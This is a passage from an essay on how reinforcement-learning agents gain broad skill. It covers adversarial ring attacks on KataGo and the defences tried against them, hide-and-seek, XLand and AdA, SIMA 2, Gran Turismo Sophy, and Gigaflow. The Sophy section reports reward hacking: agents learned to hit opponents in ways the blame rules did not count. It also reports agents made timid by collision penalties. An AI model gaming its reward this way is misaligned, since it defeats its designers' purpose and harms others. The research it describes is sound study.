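Wu suggested that the network judges whether a group will survive by a local procedure that fails on larger groups. For example, if the procedure passes information from stone to stone, it might count the same liberties twice when the chain forms a loop. This is only a guess, but it would explain why closing the ring matters so much.

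Search can correct the network's mistakes, because it plays out the moves under the real rules. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move after about 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker had also learned to set longer traps for opponents that searched more. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the decisive mistake when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

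### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In each row of the table, the attacker had trained against the program it faced.

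| Program | Defence | Attacker's wins, with the program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions for 5 months | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions for a year | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring positions for 1.4 years | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of training against attackers | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
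| New program | Transformer network | 78% (65,536) |

The attackers differed, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 does not show that the extra training made KataGo worse. The one that beat the May 2024 version used a larger, oblong ring. People could copy this attack too. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, which was its opponent in 18% of the training games, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained with, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Yet the last attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, after about a quarter as much training computation as KataGo. The attackers had varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside.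 Human players see these variations as the same trick, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others.

The defence had some effect. Another attacker, which had not taken part in the arms race, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The attackers' side of the arms race also took 18 times as much computation as KataGo's, so correcting a known attack took little computation compared with finding new ones.

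To test whether KataGo's convolutional architecture caused its weakness, the researchers trained a transformer through self-play. A convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly and so might process a ring as a whole. The transformer won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker had not trained against it but still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and after further training the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer became vulnerable to the original attacker early in its training, and more vulnerable as its play improved.

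One attack that used no ring led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions would stop it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, suspects that such attacks delay the damage until just beyond what the network can predict. If so, the weakness is an ordinary limit on looking ahead, which more search can overcome, whereas some ring attacks still work against a great deal of search.

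Newer architectures may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original attacker's games, the network cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, and it played better in general. But those games came from a fixed attacker, and KataGo's earlier defences had also worked well until someone trained a new attacker.

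KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site announced a very strong new large network in April 2026, and KataGo now also has transformer networks. The game-analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that the strongest of these makes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That improvement may not extend to fights over rings, which Tseng and colleagues' transformer misjudged even though it also played well. Testing the new networks for this weakness would require training attackers against them.

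### A missing concept, too little practice or ordinary fallibility

Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. A beginner knows that a group without liberties is lost, whatever its shape. KataGo's search also applies this rule, but its network's evaluation changes when a ring closes, even if this does not affect the fight. The network also failed to apply what it learned about one ring to another that a person would treat the same way.

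The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two versions of this view. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two errors that more training could remove, or it may have so many errors that attackers can always find another. The later experiments partly support each version. Nearly all the attacks that still worked against heavy search used rings, which suggests a single error, but training against particular rings did not remove it. Most of the attackers had started from one that already used rings, so they may have missed other kinds of mistake.

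Another explanation is that KataGo gets little practice with rings, which are rare in ordinary games. In self-play, both sides misjudge rings in the same way. Neither is likely to attack a ring that it wrongly evaluates as safe, so the games seldom expose the error. The ownership targets do not solve this, because they only cover positions that arise in training.

Another weakness shows that training on specific positions can matter a great deal. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence, until Wu added positions from it to the training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer trained without those positions and misplayed the sequence in its only loss to a professional.

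Practice has worked less well for rings than it did for the coin in CoinRun. Putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels was enough to correct the CoinRun agent's goal, but KataGo remained vulnerable after nine rounds of training in which 18% of its games were against attackers. The network probably never needed a general concept of a ring because it had lacked practice with them, and later practice taught it mainly about particular rings. More varied practice might still produce the concept. Tseng and colleagues suggest training methods that use many different strategies, much as the racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy was trained against a mixture of opponents. They consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, but they did not train a comparable program without it.

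Losing to a specialised opponent is not enough to distinguish KataGo from a human expert, because human experts have blind spots too. The original attacker trained for the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor, always against frozen versions of KataGo that could not adapt to the attack. Nobody can train against a frozen copy of a top human player, but an attacker who could would probably find a weakness.

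Tseng and colleagues propose a test that takes account of this. A program fails if, in some positions, a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better without hindsight. KataGo fails because an amateur could stop these attacks virtually every time. A human expert who lost a game to a ring would look out for the next one, while KataGo repeats the mistake until someone retrains it. The comparison with people makes it unsurprising that KataGo has some weakness, but it doesn't explain why the weakness is so elementary or has lasted so long.

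### Height without full depth

On Shepherd's account, KataGo has extraordinary height and considerable depth. It plays well on many sizes of board and against almost every opponent, but badly in one family of positions. How much this weakness matters depends on how often those positions occur. Suppose that KataGo otherwise wins every game, and that one opponent in 1,000 uses the ring attack and wins 72% of the time. KataGo then loses fewer than one game in 1,000. If every opponent uses the attack, KataGo wins only 28%. Shepherd allows common circumstances to count for more, but in Go the opponent helps to choose the circumstances, so a rare position can become common once people know that the attack works.

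The training that reduced this vulnerability also made KataGo somewhat weaker overall. After nine rounds, the modified KataGo lost 66% of its games against the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits. It was still far stronger than any person, but the undefended version would be better for someone who only wants to analyse ordinary games.

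## Hide-and-seek and XLand: curricula from competition and generated tasks

KataGo trained against copies of itself that had the same task, so both sides tended to miss the same things. In hide-and-seek the two sides have different tasks, and whatever one side learns gives the other a new problem. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used the game to test how much agents could learn from competition under a very simple reward.

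Small teams of hiders and seekers play in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. For the first 40% of each game the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider gets +1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far from the arena, so agents are never rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

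| Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Few | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the shelters and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
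| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

### How a better opponent changes the task

The reward rule stayed the same throughout, but the return from a given behaviour depends on what the opponents do. Suppose that hiders who build a shelter and ignore the ramps stay hidden 90% of the time, as long as the seekers cannot use ramps. Their average reward per step is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Locking the ramps first takes time, so it lowers the share to 85% and the average to 0.7, and training favours leaving the ramps alone. Once the seekers learn to climb, hiders who ignore the ramps stay hidden only 30% of the time and average −0.4, while those who lock the ramps still average 0.7. Training now favours locking them. (The figures are invented.)

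Researchers call this an automatic curriculum because the tasks get harder without anyone putting them in order. It also helps with the problem the Kangaroo agents had, which was that training had no successes to reinforce. A seeker faces simple shelters before good ones, so it can earn some reward at every stage.

The stages that emerged depended on the design of the environment as well as on competition. When Baker and colleagues varied the arenas less, fewer stages appeared. The designers also chose which objects the agents could move and lock, and the ramp defence was possible only because they included ramps.

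The agents found uses for these objects that the designers had not planned. They could ride boxes because the simulator lets agents push themselves along wherever they are standing, so an agent that grips the box under its feet takes the box with it. Some hiders got rid of ramps by forcing them through the arena's outer walls, and some seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that threw them into the air. Without the penalty for leaving, hiders sometimes took a box and kept running. OpenAI's project summary, *emergent tool use*, mentions strategies that "we did not know our environment supported". Whether riding a box counts as skill at hide-and-seek depends on whether the domain is the simulated game, where it is skilled play, or the real game, where people take for granted that nobody can move this way.

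### Counting, memory and building

To test whether the agents had learned anything more widely useful, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks. They compared the results with those of agents that started from random weights and agents that had first been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations in the arena.

| Task | Effect of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|
| Watch boxes disappear behind a wall and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploring first |
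| Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Build a shelter around an object | No better in the end than starting from random weights, and slightly slower |

The last result is surprising because these agents had already built shelters in a vast number of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of their play for further training to separate them, and that the network's representation of the scene was mainly what transferred. The agents also became worse at counting later in hide-and-seek training, perhaps because counting had stopped helping them win. Learning six stages of strategy for one game gave them little breadth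 outside it.

### How XLand generates tasks

AlphaZero had to train separately for each game, and DeepMind (2021) pointed out that the same was true of the hide-and-seek agents. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, tried to overcome this limitation with XLand, a program that generates 3D worlds and games to play in them.

Each world consists of tiles at different heights, joined by ramps. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The program adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and up to three players. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or briefly removes an object or player before returning it to its starting place.

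Goals combine simple statements about what is near, on, seeing or holding what. The program can negate these statements and join them with "and" and "or". A goal might be to hold the purple sphere while standing near the yellow one, or else to see the opponent. If each statement counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the reward at each step is

max( min(hold purple, near yellow), see opponent )

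An agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one, with the opponent in view, receives a reward of max(min(1, 0), 1) = 1 for that step. Each task lasts 900 steps, so the highest possible return is 900. About 200 statements of this kind, such as whether the opponent is in view, can be combined into more than 10¹⁸ goals. Hide-and-seek is one of the simplest games, in which one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen.

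Most tasks in such a huge collection are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before using a task, the training program runs it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. One possible setting accepts the task only if the agent beats the random player by more than 2 points in every run, the agent never scores above 450, and the random player averages less than 5. A task on which the agent scores between 20 and 300 would pass, but the program would reject it once the agent began to score 500.

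The right thresholds change during training, so several agents trained in parallel with different thresholds. The program periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. Over five rounds of training, the selected tasks came to involve stronger opponents and more direct competition, although nobody had asked for either. When Stooke and colleagues removed only the task selection, the agents' score on their hardest tasks (the 10th percentile, explained below) fell by about 65%.

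Reward design mattered too. In the first two rounds, an agent earned a reward for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again, which encouraged it to move things around. When both this reward and the selection of tasks were removed, agents that started from random weights learned nothing useful.

### Percentiles instead of an average

An average across tasks can hide complete failures. Suppose one agent scores 100% on four of ten tasks and 0% on the other six, while another scores 35% on all ten. The first agent has the higher average, 40% to 35%, despite failing most of the tasks.

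Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely at as few tasks as possible, and they argued that no single number could express this. They divided each score by the best score that any mixture of their trained agents could achieve, then sorted the results from worst to best. They described an agent's performance by the list of its scores from the 0th percentile, its worst task, to the 50th, its median. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. In the example, the first agent's list is all zeros and the second's is all 35s, so the second is better. If the first agent had mastered six tasks instead of four, neither would count as better, because the first would have the higher median but the second would still do better on the hardest tasks.

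This is close to measuring breadth and height separately, but the percentiles were used only to choose which agents and thresholds to keep. Training still optimised each agent's network for a single number, its average return on the tasks selected for it.

### What the XLand agents could do

The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. The researchers tested it on 11,746 tasks with new games and worlds, and it earned some reward in every task that was possible for a person. This is a weak test, since one successful step out of 900 is enough to pass. More impressively, in about 90% of games the agent reached at least 82% of the best score among the comparison agents.

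The generator could not have produced some of the 42 hand-written tasks. In one, the goal was on a higher floor and there was no ramp. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab there and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been a search for a ramp or just a habit of moving things around when stuck. The agent failed at tasks that needed several ramps. It also walked into chasms it could not get out of, a kind of trap that no training world had contained.

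Another experiment resembles Pavese's test of whether an agent's behaviour changes when its goal does. The researchers changed the agent's goal partway through each of 500 tasks, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as when it started with the new goal. It receives its goal as an input, so it can pass this test where the Atari agents could not, at least for goals made from the same statements.

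Earlier training also transferred better than it had in hide-and-seek. Thirty minutes of further training per task raised the agent's average return on a selection of the hand-written tasks from 39% to 77% of the maximum. Agents that started from random weights reached 9% in the same time.

### AdA: learning a new task in minutes

The agent's successor, AdA, had to work out the rules as well. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules such as "when the yellow sphere comes near the black cube, the sphere turns into a purple cube", and hid some of them from the agent. AdA plays the same task several times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. Its weights stay fixed, but it keeps its memory between trials, so it can use what it found out in the first trial during the second.

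AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one hand-written task, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. AdA used the first trials to try out combinations, and once it had found the right one, it collected the objects more efficiently. Human players attempted 30 such tasks and improved at about the same rate, though they complained of lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, which is very rare in XLand.

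Bauer and colleagues also trained agents without the curriculum, on tasks chosen at random from the pool, and these agents did much worse, both on their first trial and after several. A filter like the original XLand one helped a great deal. Choosing tasks by estimated regret, which also helped against wrong goals in mazes, helped even more, particularly when the agent had many trials. Each condition had only one training run, although results varied little between runs elsewhere in the study. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than those trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the bigger pool.

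### Whether fixed weights can keep revising a skill

Within a single task, AdA seems to meet Kasirzadeh and McGeer's demand that practice keep revising a skill. Its fifth attempt differs from its first because of what happened in between, and is usually better. So fixed weights don't prove that an agent has only habits.

But AdA's memory is wiped before each new task, so it forgets what it learned on the last one and never gets faster at learning. Its method of learning is fixed by training, which also limits how long it can keep improving on a task. Agents trained with up to six trials per task stopped improving after about 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained agents with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, the agents kept improving for more than half an hour. On Kasirzadeh and McGeer's view, then, AdA revises its play but not its ability to learn, which is the more general skill.

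Later systems keep more of what they learn. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a method that extracts reusable skills from a language model's work in training environments and stores them for the model to look up later. The improvement can outlast the task without changing the model's weights. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) instead retrained its agent on the agent's own experience of a new game. Google's Gemini model suggested tasks and scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent learned new skills without human demonstrations from that game.

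### Agents trained in many worlds since 2025

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini that plays games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games. It was then tested on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, a game it had never trained in. It completed at least some tasks of 26 kinds, compared with two for its predecessor. Players new to Minecraft also found the tasks hard, succeeding on about 19% of first attempts at a sample of them.

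Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to produce this ability. Without the extra training, even the larger of two Gemini models succeeded at only 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments. Most of the training data came from recordings of people playing, so reward was not the main source of the ability either. The training broadened SIMA 2's abilities in games but weakened some of its other abilities. It scored 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test.

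Other projects generate worlds made of text, databases and software tools. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that its agents outperformed strong comparison systems across 23 benchmarks, and that performance rose with the diversity of their training environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns, since going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

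The variety of training problems can matter more than their number. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a small language model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four kinds of environment did better at mathematics, which it had not trained on, than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. Targeting a model's current weaknesses can also help. Environments that *EnvHarness* adapted in this way led to more solved software problems than the same number of unmodified environments (52.1% solved) or environments from another generator (50.4%).

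Generated worlds can also rule out memorised facts as an explanation for a model's success. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes models that learned to answer questions by searching an invented world. The models did about as well in a new world with entirely different facts, and in one ten times as large. They also searched more when a question required more steps. This is good evidence that they learned a general method of searching, though all the worlds came from the same generator.

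Agents can therefore handle a broader range of held-out tasks, which has grown from arrangements of coloured blocks to unfamiliar commercial games and software tools, but the progress is uneven. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed no tasks in 24 of the 50 categories.

### Whether the designers supplied the competence

One can object that these agents still optimise a single metric, only a more elaborate one. Stooke and colleagues write the usual aim of training as the highest expected return over a distribution of tasks. For a policy π, this is

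J(π) = Σ P(e) × R(π, e)

Here *P(e)* is the probability of task *e*, and *R(π, e)* is the policy's average return on it. J is a single number, like the score in Pong. The designers choose P, and according to this objection, that choice determines what the agent becomes competent at. An agent can freeze slabs and chase opponents because the designers put slabs and opponents in its world.

The failures support the objection. The XLand agent fell into chasms because it had encountered none in training, and AdA could not use one object to move another because it had hardly ever needed to. Human demonstrations did not make up for such gaps in AdA's experience.

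The best reply is that the designers supplied problems and the agents had to find the solutions. Nobody at OpenAI told the hiders to lock the ramps. AdA couldn't have memorised an answer to each of the 25 billion tasks in its pool. It trained for 100 billion steps, and a trial lasts at least 75 steps, so it had at most 1.3 billion trials, enough to practise about 5% of the tasks once. It then adapted to tasks outside the pool. To do well on so many tasks, an agent needs methods that work across them, and the theorem about agents with many goals implies that an agent that achieves enough long goals must have learned how its world works. People depend on their surroundings too, and a basketball player still has the skill when a coach chooses the drills.

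The objection seems right about where the breadth comes from, but the reply seems right that the agents have it, which is what counts on Shepherd's account. The designers' choices also affect how far we can trust a test, though. If the test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks, they leave out the same things. If the generator never produces chasms, for example, a good score doesn't show whether the agents can cross them.

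Automating the choice of worlds makes this harder to check. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic curriculum to train agents entirely inside worlds generated by a neural network, and the agents transferred well to new environments. The network had learned from a narrower set of recorded data, so some of the variety came from the network rather than from a designer. A person can read XLand's list of tiles and statements and notice that it contains no traps, but there is no such list for a neural network. Games made by other people are a more independent test. One example is ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, where the SIMA Team described its agent as still far from perfect.

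## Gran Turismo Sophy and self-play driving: rewards with several terms

A program can check whether an agent is holding a purple sphere, but it is much harder to write one that judges who caused a crash. Driving therefore tests how well designers can combine several aims, some of them vague, in one reward. Gran Turismo Sophy is an agent that Sony AI trained to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving game for the PlayStation 4. Its makers, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, list four skills that a racer needs:

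- Car control: handling the car at the limit of its tyres' grip on a particular track.
- Tactics: passing opponents and defending against them.
- Etiquette: keeping to rules of sportsmanship that are strict but imprecise.
- Strategy: predicting what opponents will do and deciding when to try a pass.

Ten times a second, Sophy's network receives the state of its own car, the shape of the next six seconds of track, and the positions and movements of nearby cars. It outputs how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer. Its reward is a weighted sum of several terms, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand for each of three tracks. No term refers to the finishing order, although success in a race is measured by the points a team earns for its finishing places.

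### Fast laps and overtaking

The main reward term is progress, the distance in metres that the car has moved along the track since the last observation. The agent earns no progress reward while it is off the track, and it receives a penalty that increases with its speed and the time it spends there. Smaller penalties discourage hitting walls and skidding. When the researchers removed the off-track penalty, the share of laps that stayed within the boundaries fell from 98% to 90%. The average lap on the Maggiore track also slowed from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, so the penalty helped the agent drive faster as well as stay on the track.

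These terms were enough to teach car control. Within a day or two of training, Sophy was faster than 95% of the players in a large set of recorded lap times, and it took at least nine more days to gain the last tenths of a second. In July 2021 three of the world's best players tried to beat its times, one on each track, and lost by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. Quick reactions do not explain Sophy's speed. It reacts in about 25 milliseconds, compared with the 200 or more often quoted for professional athletes, but versions retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds still beat the best human lap on Maggiore.

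Progress alone did not teach the agent to race. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow, because following earned a large reward without the risk of a crash. Suppose that the car ahead does 60 metres per second and the agent could do 61. With the discounting that Sophy's training used, following is worth about 577 metres of progress and driving in front about 587. If an attempt to pass has a 2% chance of a crash that ends all progress, the agent does better to stay behind. (The speeds and the risk are invented.)

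The researchers therefore added a passing term. For each nearby opponent, it is

passing reward = old distance to the opponent − new distance to the opponent

The distance to an opponent is positive when the opponent is in front and negative when it is behind. An agent that closes a gap from 10 metres to 7 earns 3, and an agent that falls back 3 metres loses 3. The agent therefore cannot collect reward by repeatedly dropping behind an opponent and catching up again.

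### Putting etiquette into a reward

Human stewards consider the circumstances of a collision when deciding which driver to penalise, but the game reports only that two cars have touched. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the first agents received a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it, and some became too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when opponents approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over to the side of the track, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

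The team next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. It had too few labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so it wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes, and the agents learned to hit opponents in ways the rules did not count as the agents' fault. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Just over a week before the first match against top players, the agents were pushing opponents out of the way in tests. The test drivers said stewards would disqualify such agents from the event.

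The solution was a compromise with three penalties that add up. A small one applies to any contact. Another applies when the agent runs into the back of a car, and it grows with the square of the difference in speed, so it is 25 times as large for a difference of 10 metres per second as for a difference of 2. On Sarthe, the fastest track, a third applies to collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as swerving into a car on a straight.

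The penalty for any contact made the early agents timid, but not the later ones. Sony AI attributes this change to better driving near other cars and better training opponents. An agent that can drive safely beside an opponent can avoid the penalty without keeping its distance. The same reward term can therefore teach an agent to drive considerately or timidly, depending on its existing skill.

In the July match, Sophy's four cars received two collision penalties and one warning, and the four human drivers received one penalty. The numbers are small, but Sophy seems to have driven roughly as cleanly as its opponents, even though it had no measure of blame that matched the stewards' judgement. The reward is still a weighted sum of terms for progress and collisions, so a large enough gain in distance would outweigh the penalty for some contact. When the researchers removed parts of the collision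 penalties from the final design, the agents became more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

### Skills that need rare situations

A car slipstreams by driving close behind another on a long straight, which reduces air resistance and gives it extra speed to pass. The chance to do this may arise only a few times in a race, or never. The agent cannot practise some skills unless its opponents happen to create the right situation, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem. An agent that trains against an opponent that always keeps to the right also learns to pass only on the left, and a person can then easily block it by driving on the left.

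The researchers asked a retired competitive player which situations were likely to decide races on each track. On Sarthe, these were a crowded start, a slipstream pass and the difficult last bend. They then started many training runs in those situations, randomly varying the positions and speeds. In the slipstream runs, simple programs steered the opponents along chosen lines so that the agent had to pass on both sides. Other runs placed the agent anywhere on the track with up to seven opponents. On Sarthe, the agent also practised from moments just before it had lost control in earlier tests.

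Hide-and-seek and XLand depended on tasks that became harder as the agents improved, but Sophy trained on all its situations from the start. Wurman and colleagues found that it needed no sequential curriculum, and noted that its skills complement one another instead of building on earlier ones. The progress reward probably helped too, because even a beginner earns some reward within seconds in any situation.

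The researchers tested these choices in races between two teams of four cars. The teams split 39 points per race, so two equal teams would average 19.5 each. The opponents were copies of a slightly weaker version of Sophy.

| Training | Team score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.7 |
| No opponents on chosen lines | 19.4 |
| No slipstream situations | 18.6 |
| No slipstream situations, and all experience in one store | 16.7 |
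| No passing reward | 14.9 |

The passing reward mattered most, but practice in the right situations and the method of storing experience also helped. Sophy learns from random samples of its past driving, so it could lose the skill of slipstream passing if a sample happened to contain few examples. The researchers therefore stored each kind of situation separately and drew a fixed share of every sample from each store.

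### Choosing opponents and choosing a policy

Self-play alone was not suitable for racing. A human driver may brake for a bend a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent that has only raced against copies of itself is not prepared for this, so it hits the car in front and receives a penalty. Unlike a mistake in chess or Go, which can only help the opponent, a driver's mistake in a race can get another driver penalised.

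Sophy trained against a mixture of its own earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers. Agents trained against only the built-in drivers became too aggressive and caused many collisions, while agents trained against accident-prone opponents learned to avoid other cars and were no longer competitive. Both groups had the same reward, so the difference in behaviour came from the opponents.

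Sophy's skills kept fluctuating after its overall performance had stopped improving. Even with the full training method, its success rate in a slipstream test rose and fell between stages of training. One saved version might be slightly better at slipstreaming but slightly worse in a tight bend than the version before it, so the researchers could not simply use the last one.

The Sophy team saved thousands of versions of the agent and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off the track. They tested the remaining versions on particular skills, and a committee reviewed the results and videos. The best versions then raced against one another and finally against test drivers, whose opinions counted in the decision. For Sarthe, the team chose one version for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one for the rest of the race. Although training optimised a single number, the final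 agent's balance of skills came partly from people selecting versions on several criteria.

### Two matches and a missing skill

In July 2021, four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. In October they won the rematch 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers had enlarged the network, improved the training and the opponents, and adjusted some of the inputs and rewards, so the result does not show which change mattered most. At Sarthe, the leading Sophy car collided with a human driver in the first bends and fell to last place, but still won.

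Sophy also adapted its driving to its opponents. On one bend in the July match, two Sophy cars passed two human drivers who were defending the inside. The two cars took different lines, and neither was the line Sophy takes when alone. In 100 races between two versions of Sophy, the cars passed one another on many parts of the Sarthe track. This is evidence of flexible control, which Shepherd considers necessary for skill, and Sophy is unlikely to have been following a memorised route.

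Wurman and colleagues found Sophy's strategy lacking. Sophy passes at the first opportunity on a straight, even if this leaves the opponent enough room to use the slipstream and retake the position. It also fights to pass an opponent who is about to serve a penalty, whereas a person might wait for the penalty to slow that opponent down.

The discounting of later rewards may explain the first of these mistakes. In Sophy's training, a reward due in ten seconds counts for only about 35% of its full value. If the agent gains 20 metres on an opponent now and loses them ten seconds later, the passing reward is worth 20 − 7 = 13. If it waits ten seconds and then makes a pass that lasts, the reward is worth only 7. Passing too early therefore earns more reward, though it gains nothing in the race. Sophy may also have had no way to know about opponents' penalties, because the published list of the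 network's inputs does not include them. No experiment has tested either explanation, but both suggest that strategy was missing because of particular choices about the reward and the inputs.

Designers may no longer need to do all this tuning by hand. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used a language model to write reward functions from instructions in plain English. A second model compared the resulting driving, and people also gave feedback. Some of the agents were competitive with Sophy in the newer game Gran Turismo 7. People still had to say what kind of driving they wanted, but they did not have to work out how heavily to penalise a collision relative to progress along the track.

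### Gigaflow: one network with many sets of weights

Road driving, like racing, requires car control and consideration for others, but the aim is to arrive safely, and drivers answer to traffic law instead of race stewards. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human drivers. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and one network controls them all. Each has to reach a series of points. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

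The reward has nine parts. An agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and smaller amounts for keeping to its lane and moving forward. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light, and there is a very small cost for time spent driving. The training program gives each agent its own random weights for most of these. For example, the reward for a collision at *v* metres per second is

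−(α + 0.1 *v*)

Here α is a random number between 0 and 3. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is 4 for the most careful driver and 1 for the most reckless. The reward for one goal is also 1.

The network receives the agent's own reward weights as an input (reward conditioning), but not those of other agents. One network can therefore produce a population of drivers, some of whom run red lights or, rarely, drive against the traffic, and the others have to learn to cope with them. These drivers replace the opponents that Sophy's makers had to select by hand. The simulator also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason.

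Reward conditioning also lets designers change the agent's priorities after training. Changing a Gigaflow car's reward weights can make it drive more carefully or more comfortably, without the retraining that Vamplew and colleagues expected a single combined reward to require. This works only for aims that had a weight in training.

The handling of red lights shows how an agent's behaviour can differ usefully from what its reward favours. Training discounts a reward by 0.1% for every 0.3 seconds of delay. A ten-second wait therefore reduces the value of a goal just beyond the light by about 3%, and a two-minute wait reduces it by a third. If the penalty for running the light is 0.2, the agent gets more reward by waiting in the first case and by driving through in the second. To avoid teaching agents to run long lights, the designers limited red lights in training to ten seconds. The trained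 agents still waited at the much longer lights they sometimes met in tests, although they would have got more reward by running some of them.

### How well Gigaflow drives

One Gigaflow policy beat the best specialised systems on three established driving tests, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. The tests also use different criteria for good driving. In CARLA, running a red light is penalised nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while the nuPlan score doesn't include red-light violations.

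The abilities appeared in stages. In one scenario, an obstruction forces several lanes of a motorway into one. After a billion steps of training, only cars that started on the right got through. After ten billion, cars from the far lane sometimes merged, and after a hundred billion, every car merged reliably. The reward has no term for merging, but a car that cannot merge does not reach its goal.

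In simulation, Gigaflow cars drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km between police-recorded crashes. However, every car in the Gigaflow test was a copy of the same policy, with its reward weights set for caution. The result shows that these cars drive very safely among themselves, which is much easier than driving among people.

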